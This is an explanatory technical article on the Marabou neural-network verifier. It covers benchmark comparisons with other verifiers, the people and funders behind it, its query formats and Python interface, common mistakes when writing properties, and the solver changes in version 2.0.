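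Time spent on a query that times out is mostly wasted. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues calculated a limit on how often this can happen when the final answer is UNSAT. If every timeout produces four new queries, a search with t timeouts involves 4t + 1 queries, so fewer than a quarter of them time out. The share of time wasted can be much larger. If the first query uses its full 5 seconds and the four new ones take half a second each, the failed attempt takes up 5 of the 7 seconds.

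The choice of which input to divide also matters. The 2019 version ran the network on many samples to choose, which Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues found costly. Simply dividing the input with the widest range also worked reasonably well when there were few inputs, but neither method worked well when there were many. They compared the mode on eight processor cores with ordinary Marabou on one core, allowing an hour per query:

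| Networks | Inputs | Queries | Solved by ordinary Marabou, 1 core | Solved by divide and conquer, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 |
| TinyTaxiNet (locating an aircraft on a taxiway) | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 |

On the two sets of image networks, the mode solved fewer queries despite having eight times as many cores. Dividing an image query into four might halve the ranges of two pixels but leave the other 782 unchanged. The bounds hardly improve, so the solver ends up with four queries almost as hard as the original. The 2020 paper therefore added a way to divide queries by ReLU cases.

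### The 2019 evaluation

Katz, Huang and colleagues compared Marabou with Reluplex, ReluVal and Planet. Rüdiger Ehlers at the University of Bremen developed Planet, which already supported the maximum function in 2017. Unlike Reluplex, which postpones splits, Planet searches directly for a combination of cases. A SAT solver, a program for solving true-or-false formulas, selects the cases, and GLPK checks whether each partial selection is still possible.

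For this check, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each undecided ReLU with linear constraints. If the input b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output a must satisfy:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ b
- a ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

These constraints describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU. With l = −1 and u = 1, they allow a to be as high as 0.5 when b is 0, although the correct value is 0. If even these looser constraints have no solution, Planet can discard the current choice of cases and every choice that extends it. It also works out which cases caused the conflict and avoids that combination from then on.

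The evaluation used 180 queries on the ACAS Xu networks, 500 on the vehicle-collision networks (CollisionDetection), and 81 on the artificial networks with cancelling halves (TwinStream). Marabou ran in divide-and-conquer mode on four cores, with a one-hour limit per query.

| Compared with | Queries | Result for Marabou on 4 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 180 ACAS Xu | run times plotted, with no overall figure |
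| ReluVal | 180 ACAS Xu | generally slower, but faster on some queries |
| Planet | 180 ACAS Xu, 500 CollisionDetection, 81 TwinStream | generally faster |

ReluVal is missing from the last two sets because of technical difficulties. Marabou's developers attributed ReluVal's lead on the ACAS Xu networks to its stronger reasoning about the network as a whole, and planned to add more such reasoning to their own program.

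Marabou gained more from extra cores than ReluVal did. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster on average, and both programs solved all the ACAS Xu queries within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed. This is a good result for the divide-and-conquer mode, but users with an ordinary computer would still have done better with ReluVal on these networks.

In 2020, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues compared Marabou with Neurify, ReluVal's successor, using eight cores for each. In its original divide-and-conquer mode, Marabou was still much slower at proving queries UNSAT. It proved 130 ACAS Xu queries UNSAT in 48,954 seconds, an average of about 377 seconds each, while Neurify proved 133 in 1,438 seconds, an average of about 11. Marabou found more counterexamples, 45 to Neurify's 39.

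The comparison with Reluplex does not show how much the new simplex solver helped, because Marabou also used symbolic tightening and ran on four cores. A single-core test from 2020 gives a rough indication. Ordinary Marabou solved 141 of 180 ACAS Xu queries (78 percent) with a limit of one hour each. Bunel and colleagues gave Reluplex two hours per query on a similar set of 188, and it solved 79 percent. Marabou was probably faster, since it solved nearly the same share with half the time limit, but the tests used different computers and the 2020 version already included later changes.

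The 2019 evaluation also focused on speed. Katz, Huang and colleagues do not discuss whether Marabou avoided the false counterexamples that Reluplex produced on the TwinStream networks, but they published the materials needed to reproduce their experiments, so other researchers could check.

### Flexibility that Marabou hardly used

The developers acknowledged that writing an efficient simplex solver is complicated. They wrote their own partly so that it could work on linear and piecewise-linear constraints together. For example, it could take the ReLUs into account while choosing values for the linear constraints, instead of repairing the ReLUs afterwards.

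Katz, Huang and colleagues admit in their conclusion that the 2019 version did little of this. Its main loop still alternates between simplex steps and ReLU repairs, much as Reluplex did. The researchers expected that combining the two would make the solver significantly faster, but their evaluation could not test that. So far, the new solver had only removed the overhead of exchanging data with GLPK and given the developers full control over the code.

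Even with that control, Marabou's own linear solver was not the fastest available. The project's README, *Marabou*, later recommended that users who wanted the best speed use Gurobi for the linear problems instead.

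## Who has developed, funded and maintained Marabou?

Most of Marabou's authors have come from Guy Katz's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Clark Barrett's at Stanford. Three papers describe the software, one each for Reluplex, the first Marabou and version 2.0. Only Katz, Barrett and Kyle Julian, who had helped to develop the ACAS Xu networks, co-wrote all three.

### From five authors to seventeen

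Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who developed Reluplex, were all at Stanford in 2017. By 2019 Katz had moved to the Hebrew University. That July he, Derek Huang and eleven colleagues presented the first version of Marabou at a conference in New York. Five of the thirteen also co-wrote the 2024 paper on version 2.0: Katz, Barrett, Julian, Haoze Wu and Aleksandar Zeljić.

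The other twelve authors of the 2024 paper were new. Wu and colleagues give six institutions:

| Institution | Authors of the 2024 paper |
|---|---|
| Stanford University | Haoze Wu, Aleksandar Zeljić, Teruhiro Tagomori, Kyle Julian, Pei Huang, Min Wu, Clark Barrett |
| Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Omri Isac, Idan Refaeli, Guy Amir, Shahaf Bassan, Ori Lahav, Guy Katz |
| Heriot-Watt University, UK | Matthew Daggitt, Ekaterina Komendantskaya |
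| University of Strathclyde, UK | Wen Kokke |
| East China Normal University | Min Zhang |
| NRI Secure, a Japanese security company | Teruhiro Tagomori (also at Stanford) |

The 2024 paper does not identify who wrote each part of the program, but earlier papers on individual components suggest who worked on them. Many had authors from both main groups. Haoze Wu, Zeljić, Katz and Barrett wrote the 2022 paper on DeepSoI, the search procedure that version 2.0 uses by default. Amir, Wu, Barrett and Katz added support for the sign function. Isac was the first author of the paper on proof certificates, written with Barrett, Zhang and Katz. Tagomori co-wrote the paper that introduced a solving mode for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

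In papers written with Katz, Refaeli used the solver to repair networks, Lahav to shrink them and Bassan to explain them. The *Marabou* documentation lists the top contributors to the Python interface as Christopher Lazarus, Julian and "Andrew Wu", a name Haoze Wu also uses.

The three authors at British universities also develop Vehicle, a language for stating properties of systems that contain neural networks. An engineer can write a property using quantities from the problem, such as distances and angles, instead of the rescaled numbers that the network receives. Vehicle uses Marabou as its default verifier. Komendantskaya also worked with Isac, Katz and others on a formally verified proof checker.

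### Haoze Wu's move to Amherst

Wu, the first author of the 2024 paper, began his doctorate under Barrett in 2018 and finished it in 2024, according to his CV. He interned in 2021 and 2023 at VMware Research, the research group of a software company now owned by Broadcom. He also supervised students who worked on verification, including Tom Zelazny, a master's student at the Hebrew University. In 2022, Zelazny, Wu, Barrett and Katz published a method for tightening bounds.

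Wu began teaching at Amherst College in Massachusetts in autumn 2024 and is now an assistant professor there. UMass Amherst describes him as an affiliated researcher at Broadcom. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists him as an organiser of the field's annual competition, affiliated with Amherst College and VMware Research.

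Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, who are listed first and last on the 2024 paper and had done the most to link the groups, no longer share a university with each other or with Katz. Katz and Barrett had already been at different universities since 2019 and kept working together.

### Funders

Intel is the only funder that Katz and colleagues name in the Reluplex paper, and its grant covered part of the work. They also thank Neal Suchy of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Lindsey Kuper of Intel and Tim King of Google for comments and support. Kuper later wrote the 2018 paper on scalable verification with several of them. The list of funders had grown considerably by 2019:

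| Funder | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | yes | yes | – |
| US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | – | yes | – |
| FAA | – | yes | – |
| Siemens | – | yes | – |
| CURIS, Stanford's undergraduate research programme in computer science | – | yes | – |
| Ford | – | yes | yes |
| US National Science Foundation | – | yes | yes |
| US-Israel Binational Science Foundation | – | yes | yes |
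| Israel Science Foundation | – | yes | yes |
| European Research Council | – | – | yes |
| UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council | – | – | yes |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | – | – | yes |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | – | – | yes |
| Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI | – | – | yes |

The 2024 paper lists its funding by group. Five of the Stanford authors had support from the National Science Foundation, the Binational Science Foundation, a Ford Alliance project and the two Stanford centres. The Hebrew University authors had grants from the Israel Science Foundation, the Binational Science Foundation and the European Research Council (the VeriDeL project). Binational Science Foundation grant 2020250 is listed under both groups. The British authors had support from a project called *AI Secure and Explainable by Construction*, and Zhang had support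 from the Chinese foundation.

The README for *Marabou* 2.0.0 lists three funders that none of the papers mention: General Electric, IBM and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium. But it leaves out the British and Chinese funders. None of these lists gives an amount or links a grant to specific code, so they don't show who paid for most of the work.

DARPA's contribution probably came through Assured Autonomy, a programme on how to show that systems with learned components are safe. The *Marabou* entry in the programme's tools portal lists Stanford as the responsible organisation and gives the DARPA contract number, FA8750-18-C-0099. The "18" stands for the 2018 fiscal year, which fits the programme's timetable, since DARPA (2020) reported in January 2020 that the first phase had recently ended after 18 months of research. Neither page states that the contract belonged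 to the programme, but it would be odd for the portal to list a tool with a DARPA contract from the right year if the programme had not paid for it.

DARPA had research teams build their methods into demonstration systems for air, land and water, with evaluation teams led by Boeing, Northrop Grumman and a US Army vehicle centre. DARPA's report does not mention Marabou, so it is not evidence that Marabou was used in those demonstrations.

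### Code, licence and tests

Katz originally kept both Reluplex and Marabou in his personal account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The *Marabou* page in that account now directs users to a shared account, NeuralNetworkVerification, for the latest version. Marabou had probably moved there by February 2021, when a Python package with the shared account's name in its title came out.

The code has been under the modified BSD licence since 2019. Anyone may use, change and redistribute it, even in a commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright notice and disclaimer and do not use the developers' names to endorse the result. The individual authors and their institutions retain the copyright.

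Marabou is written mostly in C++, with some Python. Users compile it with CMake, a standard build tool, which also downloads the libraries Marabou depends on. Marabou runs on Linux and macOS. The developers still supported Windows in early 2021, according to *maraboupy NeuralNetworkVerification* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They have since dropped that support, but their instructions for building an old version on Windows remain available.

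The project has four kinds of automatic tests:

- Unit tests check small components.
- System tests run a complete task but can also inspect the program's internals.
- Regression tests run queries whose answers the developers already know.
- Python tests check the Python package.

The regression tests matter most for soundness. Each consists of a network, usually a property, and the expected answer, SAT or UNSAT. If a change speeds up the solver but makes it return UNSAT for a query with a known solution, the test for that query fails. The tests can only catch errors on the queries in the collection, and the routine checks do not run all of those. When a developer proposes a change, these checks run the unit, system and Python tests and the two lowest levels of regression tests, which are grouped by how long the queries take. The README for version 2.0.0 says the higher levels will run weekly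 or monthly "in the future", as the 2021 package description already did.

Good engineering helped Marabou gain at least one group of users. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* lists Marabou as the only verifier that the language supports. In April 2023 Vehicle's developers rejected Reluplex because nobody maintained it and Marabou had replaced it. On the same day they rejected α,β-CROWN, a leading rival, because it had limited compatibility, no version numbers and no packaged distribution. Speed was not among their reasons. But three of Vehicle's developers are also co-authors of Marabou 2.0, so they were hardly outsiders when they chose it.

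### Releases and current maintenance

Marabou has had few formal releases. Katz's GitHub account lists none, and the early Python package, *maraboupy-NeuralNetworkVerification*, which piwheels dates to 21 February 2021, had the version number 0.0.0. The package listed sixteen people: five newcomers and everyone who wrote the 2019 paper except Dill and Kochenderfer.

Wu and colleagues posted their description of version 2.0 on 25 January 2024, revised it on 20 May and presented it in Montreal that July. In June 2024, CAISAR, a platform that connects users to several verifiers, added support for Marabou 2.0 through the new Python package, maraboupy, according to the change log in CAISAR's OCaml package.

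PyPI still offered version 2.0.0 of maraboupy in November 2025. The package supports Python 3.8 to 3.11, although Python 3.12 came out in October 2023, before version 2.0 was announced. The prebuilt Mac packages are for Intel processors, not the Apple chips in newer Macs. PyPI has no source package for this release, so users whose computers don't match one of the builds have to get the code from GitHub and compile it.

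The best available figures on who writes Marabou's code are from June 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *maraboupy-neuralnetworkverification*, an entry in an independent index of open-source packages, listed 1,094 commits (saved sets of changes) by 46 people. The project's distribution score, which is 1 minus the most active person's share of commits, was 0.503. That person therefore made about 544 commits, and the other 45 averaged about 12 each. Commits are only a rough measure of work, since one can be anything from a corrected typo to a new solver, but the project clearly depended heavily on one programmer, whom the index does not name. At that time, 238 GitHub users had starred the repository and 86 had made their own copies.

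It is less clear who maintains Marabou now. The README lists no lead maintainer and refers readers to two files of authors and contributors. Wu's CV, from about the time he moved to Amherst, lists Marabou as the only system he was developing. In 2026 he still listed the 2024 paper among his selected work, but the newer papers on that list are on other subjects, such as checking programs that translate plain-language questions into database queries.

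The Hebrew University group is also still active. In July 2026, Isac taught a workshop on Marabou. Participants could install it with pip, Python's package installer, or compile it from the shared repository. Isac called Marabou a mature verifier but warned that the online documentation for its Python interface was outdated.

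## How does a user give Marabou a network and a property?

Marabou converts every query into an internal `InputQuery` object, which Wu and colleagues describe as holding numbered variables, their bounds, linear equations and inequalities, and non-linear constraints such as ReLU. A user can write all of these by hand or supply a network file and a property file from which Marabou generates them.

### The routes of 2019

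The first version of Marabou accepted queries in three ways. One was to write the query in C++ and compile it into the program. In the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for example, x can be variable 0, b₁ and b₂ variables 1 and 2, a₁ and a₂ variables 3 and 4, and y variable 5. These lines state that x + b₂ = 0 and that a₂ = ReLU(b₂):

```cpp
Equation e;
e.addAddend( 1, 0 );    // coefficient 1, variable 0 (x)
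e.addAddend( 1, 2 );    // coefficient 1, variable 2 (b2)
e.setScalar( 0 );       // right-hand side
query.addEquation( e );
query.addPiecewiseLinearConstraint( new ReluConstraint( 2, 4 ) );
```

This suits a developer building Marabou into a larger program. It is tedious for anyone else, because every change to the query requires recompiling.

Users could instead run the finished program on two text files, one with the network and one with the property. The network had to be in NNet, a format that Kyle Julian created for fully connected ReLU networks. For the same small network, with x between −1 and 1, the file would contain these lines after an opening comment:

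| Lines | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `2,1,1,2,` | two layers after the input, one input, one output, at most two nodes in a layer |
| `1,2,1,` | number of nodes in each layer |
| `0,` | a flag that programs ignore |
| `-1,` then `1,` | smallest and largest value of x |
| `0,0,` then `1,1,` | means and ranges for rescaling x and y (here they change nothing) |
| `1,` `-1,` then `0,` `0,` | weights and biases of the hidden nodes |
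| `1,1,` then `0,` | weights and bias of the output |

The format has no field for the activation function, so any program that reads it has to assume ReLU after every hidden layer.

The property file lists bounds and inequalities, with x for inputs and y for outputs. To check whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 while x lies between 0 and 1, the user writes:

```
x0 >= 0
x0 <= 1
y0 >= 0.5
y0 <= 1
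```

A line can also compare outputs; `+y0 -y1 <= 0` means the first output is at most the second. All the lines must hold at once, and the format has no "or". To check whether any of four advisories can beat a fifth, a user therefore needs four files and four runs, as with Reluplex.

The third route was Python, which could read networks from TensorFlow. TensorFlow stores a network as a protobuf, a compact binary file that lists the network's operations and how they connect. According to the *Marabou* documentation, the `read_tf` function takes a "frozen" graph by default, in which the trained weights are fixed constants. The user can also name the operations to treat as the inputs and the output. This allows the user to leave out a final softmax layer, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities without changing their order.

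### ONNX, VNN-LIB and the native query file

Version 2.0 made ONNX the main network format. Wu and colleagues explain that other developers of neural network verifiers were moving to it too. An ONNX file also stores a graph of operations with their weights, but it does not belong to one machine-learning library: PyTorch, TensorFlow and others can all export to it. The small network needs only three operations:

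1. `MatMul` multiplies x by the weights 1 and −1.
2. `Relu` applies ReLU to both results.
3. `MatMul` multiplies them by 1 and 1 and adds them up.

Marabou's Python interface could already read ONNX before version 2.0. Version 2.0 still accepts NNet and TensorFlow files, but Wu and colleagues expect to drop support for them eventually.

For properties, version 2.0 added a parser for VNN-LIB, the text format that many verifiers share. It borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, and puts each operator before the values it applies to. The same query becomes:

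```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.5))
(assert (<= Y_0 1.0))
```

Unlike Marabou's own property format, VNN-LIB has an "or". Suppose an image classifier has three classes and the correct one is class 0. A single line covers every way in which another class could win or tie:

```
(assert (or (and (>= Y_1 Y_0)) (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))))
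```

The user then passes both files to the program. Isac taught this combination in July 2026:

```
./Marabou model.onnx property.vnnlib
```

Marabou also has a native query file, which stores the contents of an `InputQuery` with no separate network or property. It starts with the numbers of variables, bounds, equations and other constraints, and then lists them line by line. In the small network, x + b₂ = 0 and a₂ = ReLU(b₂) would look roughly like this:

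```
1,0,0,0,1,2,1
1,relu,4,2
```

The first line is equation number 1. Its type is 0 (an equality) and its right-hand side is 0. The line then lists variables 0 and 2, each paired with coefficient 1. The other line is constraint number 1, a ReLU with output variable 4 and input variable 2.

All of Marabou's interfaces can read and write this file. A user can build a query in Python, save it with `saveQuery`, and solve it on another machine from the command line. The file is also convenient for reporting bugs to the developers, since it contains the exact constraints that triggered the problem.

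### One query in two Python styles

Wu and colleagues illustrate the Python interface with a small query: can a network's first output be at most half its second when its first input is at least 0.1? The older style, with slightly different names, looks like this:

```python
from maraboupy import Marabou

network = Marabou.read_onnx("model.onnx")
x = network.inputVars[0]
y = network.outputVars[0]
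network.setLowerBound(x[0], 0.1)
network.addInequality([y[0], y[1]], [1, -0.5], 0)
result = network.solve()
```

`read_onnx` loads the network and creates a variable for every value in it. The next two lines fetch the numbers that identify the input and output variables, such as 0 or 57. The solver searches for the variables' values later. `setLowerBound` requires the first input to be at least 0.1.

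`addInequality` takes a list of variables, a list of coefficients and a constant. It requires the weighted sum of the variables to be at most the constant, according to Marabou's description of the function. The condition y₀ ≤ 0.5y₁ must therefore be written as 1·y₀ − 0.5·y₁ ≤ 0. It is easy to get a sign wrong in this step, and Marabou will not detect the mistake.

Version 2.0 added a layer that lets users write the conditions almost as they would on paper. Two lines replace the calls to `setLowerBound` and `addInequality`:

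```python
network.addConstraint(Var(x[0]) >= 0.1)
network.addConstraint(Var(y[0]) <= 0.5 * Var(y[1]))
```

Users import `Var` from the module `maraboupy.MarabouPythonic`. It turns a variable's number into an object that Python can use in formulas. Without it, `x[0] >= 0.1` would only compare that number with 0.1. Both styles give the solver the same query.

If the answer is SAT, `solve` returns a dictionary with a value for every variable, including those inside the network. The user can look up the inputs and run the original network on them. The dictionary is empty if the answer is UNSAT, but also after a timeout, so a script that checks only for an empty dictionary can report an unfinished run as a proof. Recent versions avoid this problem by also returning the status in words, but the older online documentation lists only the dictionary and the run's statistics.

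Marabou's *ONNX Example* shows both answers on a network that maps an 8-by-16-pixel image to two numbers. Each pixel value can lie between 0.47 and 0.53. Marabou answers SAT when the first output must be at least 6 and UNSAT when it must be at least 7, so the output's maximum over these images is at least 6 and below 7. Further queries could narrow this range.

Many exported networks can process several inputs at once, so their arrays have an extra first dimension for the batch. For these networks, `inputVars[0]` refers to the whole input instead of its first value, and the code above needs `inputVars[0][0]`. Printing the shape of the arrays before writing any constraints is a simple way to check for this.

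### Mistakes that give a misleading answer

Many networks take rescaled inputs, so a property's bounds need the same rescaling. ACAS Xu property 1 concerns an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away, but the network's input is the distance minus 19,791.091, divided by 60,261, so the lower bound becomes 0.6. The outputs are also rescaled, so the limit of 1,500 on the clear-of-conflict score becomes about 3.991.

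By default, `read_nnet` leaves these conversions to the user. With the option `normalize=True`, Marabou builds them into the network's first and last layers, so the user can write the bounds in feet. An ONNX network includes the conversions only if whoever exported it added them.

Using the wrong units can make a property appear proved when it has not been. If a user requires the distance to be at least 55,947.691 but enters the correct rescaled maximum of about 0.68, no input satisfies both bounds. Marabou therefore returns UNSAT at once, whatever the network does. The user can check for this mistake by removing the conditions on the outputs and solving the query again. The result should be SAT, because some permitted input must exist.

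Missing bounds cause other problems. The query about the two outputs gives the first input no upper limit and any other inputs no limits at all. Marabou might then find a counterexample with a pixel value of 10,000, which no camera could produce. Bound tightening also achieves little when the ranges are infinite, and Marabou can stop with an error if some remain infinite after preprocessing. The code above illustrates the syntax but would make a poor query, whereas the documentation's example bounds every input.

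Beginners may also mistakenly enter the property instead of its violation. To check that the first output always exceeds half the second, an engineer should search for an input where y₀ ≤ 0.5y₁. If the engineer enters y₀ ≥ 0.5y₁ instead, SAT means only that at least one input satisfies the property or is on the borderline, so other inputs could still violate it.

A property with several parts is harder to negate. Suppose y₀ must exceed both y₁ and y₂. The property is violated if y₀ ≤ y₁ or y₀ ≤ y₂. Two calls to `addInequality` would require both inequalities to hold at once, so an UNSAT result would not rule out an input that satisfies only one. The user can instead run a separate query for each inequality or use `addDisjunctionConstraint`, which accepts a list of alternatives.

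A user can also check that Marabou has read the network correctly. The `evaluate` functions calculate the output for a given input with either Marabou or the original software. In the documentation's example, the two results must agree to within one millionth. Comparing them can reveal an error in reading the file, but not a mistake in the property.

### Constraints written by hand

Most queries on a single network need only a network file and a property file. In Python, users can also add their own variables and constraints, which Wu and colleagues present as one of Marabou's main strengths. This flexibility matters most in three situations.

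Some properties involve more than one run of a network. Suppose a network estimates risk from two inputs, and raising the first should never lower the estimate. No single input can violate this property, because a violation is a pair of inputs. The query therefore contains two copies of the network, with inputs x₀, x₁ and x₀′, x₁′ and outputs y and y′, and adds:

- x₀′ ≥ x₀
- x₁′ = x₁
- y′ ≤ y − 0.01

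Marabou's inequalities allow equality, so without the 0.01 margin, the condition would be y′ ≤ y and two identical inputs would count as a violation. With the margin, an UNSAT result proves that raising the first input never lowers the estimate by 0.01 or more. A query can also include different networks, or feed the output of one into another. Researchers have used such queries to find loops in a robot's behaviour and to test a classifier on images from a generator.

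Other properties concern nodes inside the network. The user can require a ReLU to be active by setting the lower bound of its input variable to 0, or inactive by setting the upper bound to 0. The Python network object keeps a list of all its ReLUs with their input and output variables, so the user can fix a whole pattern of active and inactive nodes with a short loop.

Finally, some models are difficult or impossible to store in ONNX. Wu and colleagues give two examples: a graph neural network that schedules computing jobs, and quantised networks, which replace floating-point numbers with integers to save memory and time. PyTorch could not save its quantised models in standard ONNX, but researchers could describe the arithmetic with Marabou's `Round` and `Clip` constraints. (`Clip` cuts off values outside a fixed range.)

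To build a query from scratch, the user creates an empty `MarabouCore.InputQuery()`, sets the number of variables, and adds equations and activation functions one by one. The user then has to encode the network correctly as well as the property. If the constraints differ from the real model, Marabou's result will apply to a different network.

### Recovering the layers

A hand-written query lists constraints in no particular order, without grouping them into layers. Some of Marabou's best bound tightening works layer by layer, so version 2.0 tries to reconstruct the layers with a method called `constructNetworkLevelReasoner`. The method starts with the variables the user has marked as inputs and repeatedly looks for others that follow from those it has already placed in a layer.

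For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it goes as follows:

1. Only x is in place. The equations b₁ = x and b₂ = −x each contain one new variable, so b₁ and b₂ form the next layer. The equation y = a₁ + a₂ contains three new variables and has to wait.
2. The inputs of both ReLUs are now in place, so their outputs, a₁ and a₂, form a layer.
3. Only y is still missing from y = a₁ + a₂, so it forms the last layer.

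Marabou stores the network as a graph in which a layer can take input from several earlier layers. It can therefore handle residual connections, which skip over layers, and several copies of a network joined end to end.

The method fails if the user has not marked any inputs, or if the constraints are circular, so that no variable comes first. It can also fail because of how the equations are written. For example, u + v = x and u − v = 2x determine both u and v, but each equation contains two new variables, so the method cannot process either one first. Rewriting them as u = 1.5x and v = −0.5x solves the problem.

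Marabou can still solve a query without the layers, but it cannot use network-level reasoning, so it usually needs more splits and may time out on a query that would otherwise take minutes. Users who write their own constraints therefore have a practical reason to define each variable in terms of earlier ones.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed much less than Marabou's Python interface. A query could involve only one network, with one input array and one output array. To compare two networks, users first had to merge them into a single ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that nobody deploys the merged file, and that merging prevents a solver from using bounds from one copy of a network for another copy.

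Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, and different solvers came to accept incompatible variants. It did not precisely define the mathematical problem that a query represented, and users could not specify whether they wanted an answer about real numbers or about the floating-point numbers that computers use.

Matthew Daggitt, who had also co-written the Marabou 2.0 paper, announced the new standard on 14 December 2025. (The two version numbers have nothing to do with each other.) A VNN-LIB 2.0 query declares its networks before stating any conditions. After a line with the version number, the query about the risk estimate could read:

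```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1,2])
  (declare-output W real [1,1]))
(assert (>= V[0,0] X[0,0]))
(assert (== V[0,1] X[0,1]))
(assert (<= W[0,0] (- Y[0,0] 0.01)))
```

The line `equal-to f` specifies that both declarations refer to the same network, so the solver can reuse bounds. The keyword `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Users can also declare hidden nodes and put conditions on them.

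Roy and colleagues point out that many solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers, although the deployed network rounds at every step, so a proof about the real-valued function may not hold for the deployed network. The standard still permits such proofs, but only if the person writing the query chooses the type `real` and so accepts that risk. Otherwise the query names a machine type such as `float32`, and the solver has to reason about that type's arithmetic. Marabou reasons about real-valued constraints, so it would suit `real` queries.

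The meaning of a query also depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB in terms of a "network theory", a list of what any model format must supply: its number types, its arrays, its models, and the function each model computes. A new ONNX release requires a new theory but not a new VNN-LIB. They wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to make sure it is consistent.

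Marabou probably does not read VNN-LIB 2.0 yet. Marabou's packaged version 2.0.0 came out before the standard. In July 2026, Isac still demonstrated Marabou with a `.vnnlib` file and said the format was undergoing a major update, but did not mention support for the new version. VNN-LIB 1.0 also remained in use elsewhere, since a January 2026 workshop programme on the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) site covered both versions.

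Upgrading Marabou to VNN-LIB 2.0 should not be very hard. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, listed three steps: add one of the ready-made parsers, adapt the code that processes the property, and support a new standard command line. One of the parsers is in C++, Marabou's main language. Daggitt also planned to have students help solver developers upgrade. Marabou can already handle several networks and hidden nodes, so most of the task would be translation. Solvers that conform to the standard must also answer a `supports` command with a list of their capabilities, and VNN-LIB collects these lists in a solver database that users can search.

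### DNNV and Vehicle

Some users never write a Marabou query themselves. DNNV is a front end for nine verifiers, including Marabou, Reluplex and Planet. The user writes a property once, in a small language based on Python, and picks a verifier on the command line:

```
dnnv property.dnnp --network N network.onnx --marabou
```

A DNNV property begins with `Forall` and states what should be true. In the project's robustness example, every image within a distance epsilon of a given picture must get the same class as that picture. DNNV derives the violation and translates it for the chosen verifier, which removes one common source of mistakes. Users can change epsilon on the command line without editing the file, and can save any counterexample.

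This makes DNNV useful for comparing verifiers on the same problem, and its developers supply the ACAS Xu benchmarks ready to run. But DNNV requires Python 3.7 to 3.9, and even 3.9 stopped receiving security updates in October 2025. A new user may find it easier to install Marabou directly or to use the project's Docker image, which includes the required software.

Vehicle is more ambitious. The user defines the conversion to the network's rescaled inputs once and then states every property in the original units. With suitable definitions of `validInput` and `normalise`, the query about the two outputs would become:

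```
forall x . validInput x =>
  network (normalise x) ! 0 > 0.5 * network (normalise x) ! 1
```

Here `!` selects an element of an array. Vehicle works out the violation and the rescaled bounds, then passes the resulting queries to Marabou. Wu and colleagues write that Vehicle's developers chose Marabou as the default because it accepts a wider range of constraints than more specialised verifiers.

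Vehicle is also meant to connect Marabou to theorem provers such as Agda, so that a proof about a whole system, for instance a car and its controller, can rely on a property that Marabou has verified. These provers can reason about the whole system but cannot handle a large neural network inside it, while Marabou analyses only the network.

Vehicle's developers list DNNV among the further backends they are considering. Adding it could give Vehicle's users access to several more verifiers at once.

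## What changed inside the solver between 2019 and Marabou 2.0?

The solver was largely different by version 2.0. Marabou now rewrites the query before the search starts, tightens bounds with stronger analyses, and searches with a procedure called DeepSoI instead of Reluplex's repairs. It also supports twelve types of non-linear constraint, up from two.

The engine still coordinates the work. It passes each query from the preprocessor to the network-level reasoner, which keeps track of the network's layers, and then to the SMT solver, which makes the case splits. Two modules outside the engine can run it repeatedly, one to spread a query over several processors and the other to handle smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

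### From two constraint types to twelve

Wu and colleagues list the two original types, ReLU and maximum, and ten new ones:

| Constraint | Meaning | How Marabou settles it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | case splits |
| Maximum | the largest of several values | case splits |
| Disjunction | at least one of several sets of linear conditions holds | case splits |
| Sign | 1 or −1, depending on the sign of x | case splits |
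| Absolute value | x without its sign | case splits |
| Leaky ReLU | x if positive, otherwise x times a small factor | case splits |
| Round | the nearest whole number | case splits |
| Clip | x, cut off at a lower and an upper limit | case splits |
| Sigmoid | an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | refinement loop |
| Tanh | an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 | refinement loop |
| Softmax | turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1 | approximation only |
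| Bilinear | the product of two variables | approximation only |

The eight constraint types that Marabou handles by case splitting are piecewise-linear and share the interface from 2019. The other four cannot be described by a finite list of linear cases, so they belong to a new abstract class, NonlinearConstraint.

Softmax and products of variables occur in the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind language models. Marabou can use these constraints to tighten bounds and can replace them with looser linear ones, which is sometimes enough to prove UNSAT. If the approximation is too loose, Marabou has no other procedure for solving the query.

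### Turning case splits into changes of bounds

The preprocessor now prepares every piecewise-linear constraint for splitting. In the 2019 version, splitting y = max(x₁, x₂) into cases and choosing the one where x₁ is larger could add the equation y = x₁. Simplex then had to recompute its whole table of equations, and the solver had to keep a copy of the old table in case it needed to undo the choice.

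Version 2.0 instead adds two auxiliary variables, s₁ and s₂, before the search starts:

- y − x₁ = s₁, with s₁ ≥ 0
- y − x₂ = s₂, with s₂ ≥ 0

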